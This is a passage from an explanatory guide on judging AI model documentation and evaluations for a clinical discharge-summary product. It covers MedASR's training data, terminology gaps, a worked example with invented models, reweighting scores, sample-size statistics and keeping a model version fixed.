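Google's *Model documentation* for MedASR shows how a description of training data can help developers anticipate where a model will perform worse. Google reports word error rates of 6.6% to 9.3% on four sets of medical dictation. Behling used the same basic transcription method and got 17.9% on Eka and 42.8% on PriMock57. A careful reader could have expected worse results on both, because the document describes the training data as about 5,000 hours of physicians' dictation, mostly by native English speakers raised in the United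 States. The data includes no consultations between doctors and patients.

The source of the test data is just as informative. Three of Google's four test sets came from the same private collection as the training recordings. A low error rate on them shows that the model works on similar dictation but gives little idea of how well it handles another country's drug names.

Dates can help developers identify terms a model may lack. Google cautions that MedASR may not recognise medications and procedures introduced in the past ten years. Similarly, a language model may lack terms that appeared after its training cut-off, and even a drug approved a month before the cut-off may appear in too few documents for the model to learn much about it. *CLINIC* (2025) tested models on the names of drugs approved after the models' training had ended. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, while medical models and small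 open models did poorly.

A term-level score would be the most direct warning that a model handles specialised terminology poorly. Google measured MedASR's error rate on medical words but published only the overall rates. It also had people check 100 outputs for errors in areas such as medication names and doses, but reported only that the results were acceptable under its own policies. A company that wants to use MedASR could reasonably ask Google for both sets of figures, since it already has them.

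If a foundation model's documentation lists only "healthcare" as a training domain, developers learn little about how well the model handles clinical terms. "Healthcare" could mean research papers, patient forums or hospital notes, and only the notes are likely to contain many uses of abbreviations such as "AVSS" (afebrile, vital signs stable). Jia and colleagues suggest that developers could estimate a model's performance in a specialty by searching its training text. In one abbreviation test, the correlation between a term's frequency in the text and models' accuracy on it was 0.56 to 0.72. Developers can search the text only if it is public, as it is for Olmo 3. With most commercial models, they have to test the terms directly.

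### Whether developers can close the gap

Looking up terms during transcription can recover many that would otherwise be missed. *MedAstra* (2026) reports a test on medical terms that are easily confused in speech. The plain transcript contained 58.9% of the rare terms. MedSpeak, an earlier correction method that uses a database of how medical terms sound and relate to one another, raised this to 71.6%. MedAstra, which retrieves likely terms from the speech itself, reached 81.9%. It recovered more than half of the rare terms missing from the plain transcript, but still missed almost one in five of all the rare terms.

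Gains on a task can come from fine-tuning rather than from correcting terms. *MedSpeak* (2026) reports 93.4% accuracy on spoken medical questions, compared with 50% to 56% for models without fine-tuning. But a fine-tuned model that received perfect transcripts, without MedSpeak's corrections, scored 92.5%. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from fine-tuning, and a developer who added only the term correction would probably see a much smaller gain.

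Fine-tuning on relevant text can help a model that lacks specialised vocabulary. In the study by Jia and colleagues, Llama 2 13B scored 61% on MedLingo, and a version with further training that included hospital notes scored 84%. Some of those notes came from the same hospital collection as the test, so the gain might be smaller elsewhere. Medical versions of Llama 3 did no better than the originals. Both small models scored 64%, while the large medical model scored 80% and the large original scored 83%.

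A model's medical label is weak evidence that it handles medical terms well. Alkaeed and colleagues found that medical training didn't consistently make small models less sensitive to rewording. In open-ended questions, one of the medical models that Mo and colleagues tested treated nearly every name as a real drug, including complete nonsense.

Asking a language model to tidy a transcript can also add errors. In *AI_LectureNote* (2026), a small study of medical lectures in Korean and English, a rewrite confused two classes of cancer drug. Looking up facts in an official register is safer than relying on a model's memory. In *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*, the system that searched such sources found Prednisone Intensol, although GPT-5 did better without it on some broader questions.

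The discharge-summary company could start with a glossary of each hospital's abbreviations and codes, and include the relevant entries with every note. It should test the glossary on notes that nobody consulted when writing it, running each note through the model with and without the entries. Some of those notes should use a listed abbreviation in a different sense. Otherwise, the company might not notice if an entry defining "d/c" as "discontinue" led the model to tell patients to stop drugs they were going home with.

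## A worked example: checking documentation against a stated requirement

The discharge-summary company can turn its needs into six tests and look in a model's card for evidence on each. The model in this example, Alder, its card, a rival called Birch, and all scores and prices given for them are invented. The six tests leave out reading level because software can measure it on every summary before a patient sees it.

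The last column of the table lists evidence as direct if the maker measured the same outcome on similar inputs, and as indirect if the company has to infer the outcome from something else.

| Requirement | Pass mark | Field to check | What Alder's card contains | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No omitted medication change | No omissions in 300 summaries, for each language and type of note | Results on summarising | Nothing on omissions | Absent |
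| No invented medication change | None in the same summaries | Results on invented content | Guesses on 12% of the factual questions it can't answer | Indirect |
| Adequate Spanish | Bilingual clinicians find 90% of summaries clear and natural | Results by language | Spanish general-knowledge score, at 96% of the English one | Indirect |
| Correct abbreviations | Every abbreviation right in 90% of summaries | Results by type of input | 93.5% of English summaries, with results for two types of note | Direct, for English |
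| Affordable | At most 5 cents a summary | Price list | Price per million tokens | Indirect |
| Stable version | The same version available for 12 months | Version and retirement policy | A fixed identifier, supported for 12 months | Direct |

The company has no evidence on its most important requirement. That isn't a reason to reject Alder, because other makers probably haven't counted omitted medication changes either. But direct evidence can rule a model out early. If Alder's maker planned to retire it in two months, the company could reject it without checking anything else.

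Suppose Alder costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Summarizing a 3,000-token note in 600 tokens then costs 1.2 cents. If the model also writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning, billed as output, the total is 3.2 cents. The software around a model can also change the cost. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agent tools that reached the same accuracy with GPT-5.4 on one benchmark at different costs.

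### Reweighting a published average

Alder's maker tested 1,000 English notes, of which 900 were ordinary and 100 were dense with abbreviations. Alder got every abbreviation right in 95% of the ordinary notes and 80% of the dense ones. The company's notes are 40% ordinary and 60% dense, so it should weight the two scores differently:

| Mix of notes | Calculation | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's test, 90% ordinary and 10% dense | 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 80 | 93.5% |
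| Company's notes, 40% ordinary and 60% dense | 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 80 | 86% |

Alder reaches the 90% mark on the maker's mix of notes but not on the company's. It would reach 90% only if dense notes made up no more than a third of the total.

This calculation assumes that Alder would also get 95% of the company's ordinary notes and 80% of its dense ones right. The company's dense notes may be harder, for example because they contain local ward codes. If Alder got only 70% of them right, the average would be 80%.

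The US standards agency NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Reweighting relies on the second, which is less certain. The test had 100 dense notes, so Alder's true score on such notes could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 87%. Even if the 95% is exact, the company's average could be anywhere from about 81% to 90%. Dense notes were a tenth of the maker's test but are more than half of the company's work, so reweighting gives the error in that smaller sample more weight.

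Birch's card gives a single average of 94%. It looks slightly better than Alder's 93.5%, but the company can't reweight it, and it could hide a very poor score on dense notes.

### Records that show how a test was run

Reweighting would be easier to trust if the company could see the maker's test notes and Alder's summaries of them. Researchers have proposed standard records for this purpose, including Every Eval Ever, a file format for test results that the EvalEval Coalition launched in February 2026. A record states who ran the test, which model they used, how they accessed it, the settings, and what the score means. An optional second file holds item-level results, meaning the prompt, output and score for each question.

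With item-level results for Alder, the company could sort the 1,000 notes by its own definition of "dense" and check how the maker had counted errors. If it also had item-level results for Birch on the same notes, the company could compare the two models note by note without running either.

Item-level records can also expose faulty tests. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared the results with published records. On one reasoning test, the published outputs of the Pythia model were empty and had scored zero, but the new runs produced answers, a few of them correct. A reader who saw only the average score would have blamed the model's reasoning. Settings and software also affect scores. Published scores for Meta's LLaMA 65B on the MMLU knowledge test include 63.7 and 48.8 because the testers used different software.

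*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that makers and researchers should publish item-level results by default. It introduces OpenEval, a repository of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. One objection is that publishing test questions makes train-test overlap more likely. The paper considers this manageable, but hospital notes raise a further problem because they are private. A maker could publish results on invented notes, or publish the type and score of each real note without its text.

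Evidence of adoption is mixed. *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* reports that the EvalEval Coalition's collection has grown to about 229,000 results for more than 22,000 models. Drupal, a web-publishing project, chose the format for its own AI tests, according to its *Cross-project result envelope tracking*. But the collection includes results that contributors converted from leaderboards and papers, so its size doesn't show that model makers have changed how they report results.

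Many of the records also leave out details of how the test was run. Averaged across the 31 source formats, only 23% of results included the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, and 27% included the platform on which the model ran. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined these records with information about benchmarks and found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the model's maker and an outsider had reported results. The outsiders included 16.6% of those basic settings on average, while the makers included none.

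Independent checks were also rare, as 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. The collection also over-represents English, so it would probably help least with the Spanish requirement.

Hugging Face displays scores on a model's page in its own, simpler format, which its *Evaluation Results* describes as a work in progress. The format requires only the benchmark, the task and the score. Notes on the setup and a link to the outputs are optional. A "verified" badge there means that the test ran on Hugging Face's own service. On the EvalEval site, a similar mark means that the results came through the organisation's official account, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Get a verified checkmark*, so it doesn't show that the scores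 are right.

### What the maker can publish and what only the company can test

Makers could reasonably publish much more than they do. Alder's maker knows the settings, prompts and number of notes in its own tests. Publishing them would take little work and reveal almost nothing about how it trained the model. It could also list the languages and tasks it has not tested. NIST is drafting guidance that lists the fields public documentation of models and datasets should or could include, which may make such omissions easier to spot.

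Omissions are less clear-cut. A maker could test for them once on invented clinical notes, but the company would still need its own test, because its glossary, prompt and notes all affect the result. No maker can measure how a model handles abbreviations the maker has never seen, or decide which errors a hospital will tolerate. A NIST draft from August 2026 similarly sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build assessments around their own objectives.

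Before testing, the company should read the terms of service. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that six of nine companies offering models through an API restrict benchmarking, either explicitly or through broader clauses about competing products. A customer testing a model for its own product seems an unlikely target of these restrictions, but it should ask permission before publishing a comparison.

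### How many notes to test

The number of notes depends on what the company wants to know. To estimate a percentage, Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025), in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*, use

*n* = *z*² × *m*(1 − *m*) / *ε*²

where *m* is the expected score, *ε* is the margin of error and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For a score near 90% and a margin of 3 points, *n* is 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03², or about 385 notes. Halving the margin to 1.5 points would take four times as many. The formula assumes a random sample of the notes the product will receive, so 385 tidy notes from one department would not do.

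Rare errors need a different calculation. If a test of *n* cases finds no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* explains. This is approximately 3 / *n*. For 300 cases the limit is 0.99%, so a test with no failures supports a failure rate below 1%. Every note in this test must record a medication change, because otherwise the model has no change to omit.

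Finding no omissions in 300 test summaries can't establish that a model never omits anything. If the company produces 20,000 summaries a year, a rate just below 1% would mean almost 200 with an omission. A model that omits a change in one summary in 200 is also below 1%, but it has only a 22% chance of passing the test. To allow one omission and still support a rate below 1%, the company would need to test about 473 summaries and choose that rule before seeing any results.

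Each subgroup needs its own count. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug-safety specialists can apply the 3 / *n* rule separately to groups such as age bands. Suppose the company finds no omissions in 300 summaries, of which 240 are in English and 60 in Spanish. The upper limit is 1.2% for English but 4.9% for Spanish.

The usual formula for error bars is unreliable for small groups. If none of 30 summaries contains an error, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, although the true error rate could be almost 10%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova warn that such formulas usually understate uncertainty badly when a test has fewer than a few hundred cases, and they recommend alternatives (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 2025).

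The company therefore needs 300 summaries for each combination of language and note type. All its notes are in English, so the model can summarise each one in both languages. That takes 300 ordinary notes and 300 dense ones, which yield 1,200 summaries. At ten minutes per summary, clinicians would need 200 hours to check one model. The 600 notes are also more than enough to estimate accuracy on abbreviations, provided the company weights the two types 40/60 in the average.

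A model may also summarise the same note differently each time. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) gives separate counts for the problems a model solved in all three runs and those it solved at least once. The company could do the same with a subset of its notes. Repeated runs can't replace additional notes, however, because three summaries of one note all test the same abbreviations.

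### Comparing two models on the same notes

The company should give Alder and Birch the same notes, so that neither gets an easier set. It can then use the exact McNemar test, which counts only the notes on which the two models differ, as in the drug-name comparison. Suppose Alder alone gets every abbreviation right in 27 of the 600 notes, and Birch alone does so in 12. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2.4% of the time.

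Using the same notes also makes the test smaller. Let *g* be the true gap between the models and *d* the share of notes on which only one of them is right. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs about

*N* = 7.85 × (*d* − *g*²) / *g*²

notes, according to a formula that Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applies to language models. If one model is right 90% of the time and the other 86%, and they differ on 12% of notes, *N* is about 581. With separate notes for each model, the company would need about 1,030 for each. Across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the shared design typically needed less than half as many questions.

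Small gaps are hard to confirm even with large tests. MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge benchmark, has 12,032 questions, yet four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in its top ten were too small for a test of that size to detect reliably. The number rose to six when Kotawala allowed for similarities between questions on the same subject. Discharge notes have the same problem, because one doctor's notes may share a template and abbreviations. The company should therefore draw its 600 notes from many doctors and departments.

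A real difference between two models' scores can also be unimportant in practice. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends choosing the number of cases in advance, based on the smallest difference that would be clinically important. For this company, one omitted instruction to stop a drug probably matters more than a two-point lead on abbreviations.

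### Checking that the model is the one tested

Test results apply to one version of a model, but the name a customer uses may refer to different versions over time. *Curbside Chatbots*, an audit of mental health advice from 41 models, found that only five offered a dated snapshot, a fixed copy with its release date in the name. The researchers accessed the other 36 through an alias or version identifier, some of which the maker can update without notice. To keep some record of what they had tested, they saved the model name returned with each response and, when available, a code identifying the system's configuration.

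A model name without a date may still refer to a fixed version. Abraham and Bucknall report that Anthropic has documented its undated identifiers as fixed versions since Claude 4.6, but *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) treats them as open to silent change. *HarvestBench* (2026) shows why a customer can't settle the matter by experiment. Its request for Claude Sonnet 5 returned a response with the same undated name and no build number, so the company has to rely on the maker's written policy.

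Other names can refer to different versions over time. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Of the nine API providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined, five documented identifiers that let customers stay on a fixed version, and only two published a list of the version each alias currently referred to. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one in the published safety tests.

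The company should test Alder through the host it will use after launch, because hosts can serve the same model differently. Microsoft's Azure service adds content filters that OpenAI's own API lacks. Compression can increase errors on medical terms, and of the seven hosts in the study, only Together AI states how far it has compressed each model. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of faults in software built on language models, recommends specifying a fixed model version, recording it with every run, and changing it only through a formal review.

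### The decision and later updates

The company writes its prompt and abbreviation glossary using a separate set of notes, then runs the final test once. The results below are invented.

| Requirement | Pass mark | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions in English, ordinary and dense notes | 0 of 300 in each | 0 and 0 | 0 and 2 |
| Omissions in Spanish, ordinary and dense notes | 0 of 300 in each | 0 and 3 | 1 and 4 |
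| Invented medication changes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear and natural Spanish | 90% | 94% | 95% |
| Correct abbreviations in English, weighted 40/60 | 90% | 93.0% | 90.2% |
| Cost per summary | 5 cents | 3.2 cents | 2.4 cents |
| Same version for 12 months | Yes | Yes | No, moving alias |

Alder's score on abbreviations is 7 points above the estimate from its card, probably because of the glossary. Alder passes every test in English, so the company launches it for English-speaking patients. Birch is cheaper and writes slightly better Spanish, but it omitted medication changes in both languages.

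Alder's three omissions in Spanish all came from dense notes. Until the company fixes the cause, a clinician who reads Spanish must check every Spanish summary of a dense note before the patient receives it. The company can't relax the pass mark now that it has seen the results. It also needs 300 new dense notes for the retest, because it will have used the old ones to find the fault.

Later changes require further tests. Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers disclose or retest after a model's abilities shift, its behaviour drifts measurably, or a new component such as a filter is added. The company could adapt this proposal to its own product.

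| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| New model version | All six requirements |
| New prompt or glossary | Omissions, inventions and abbreviations, in both languages |
| New host or compressed version | Omissions, inventions, abbreviations and cost |
| New content filter | Blocked or incomplete summaries, especially for notes about opioids or overdoses |
| Different reasoning setting | Omissions, inventions, abbreviations and cost |
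| No announced change | The same 50 notes every week |

The weekly check would catch only large changes. A sample of 50 notes would contain at least one omission 92% of the time if the omission rate rose to 5%, but only about 39% of the time if it rose to 1%. When the maker releases a new version, the company can run the old and new versions on the same notes and keep using the old one until the new one passes. Alder's maker has promised 12 months of support, so the company should start testing a replacement well before the year is up.
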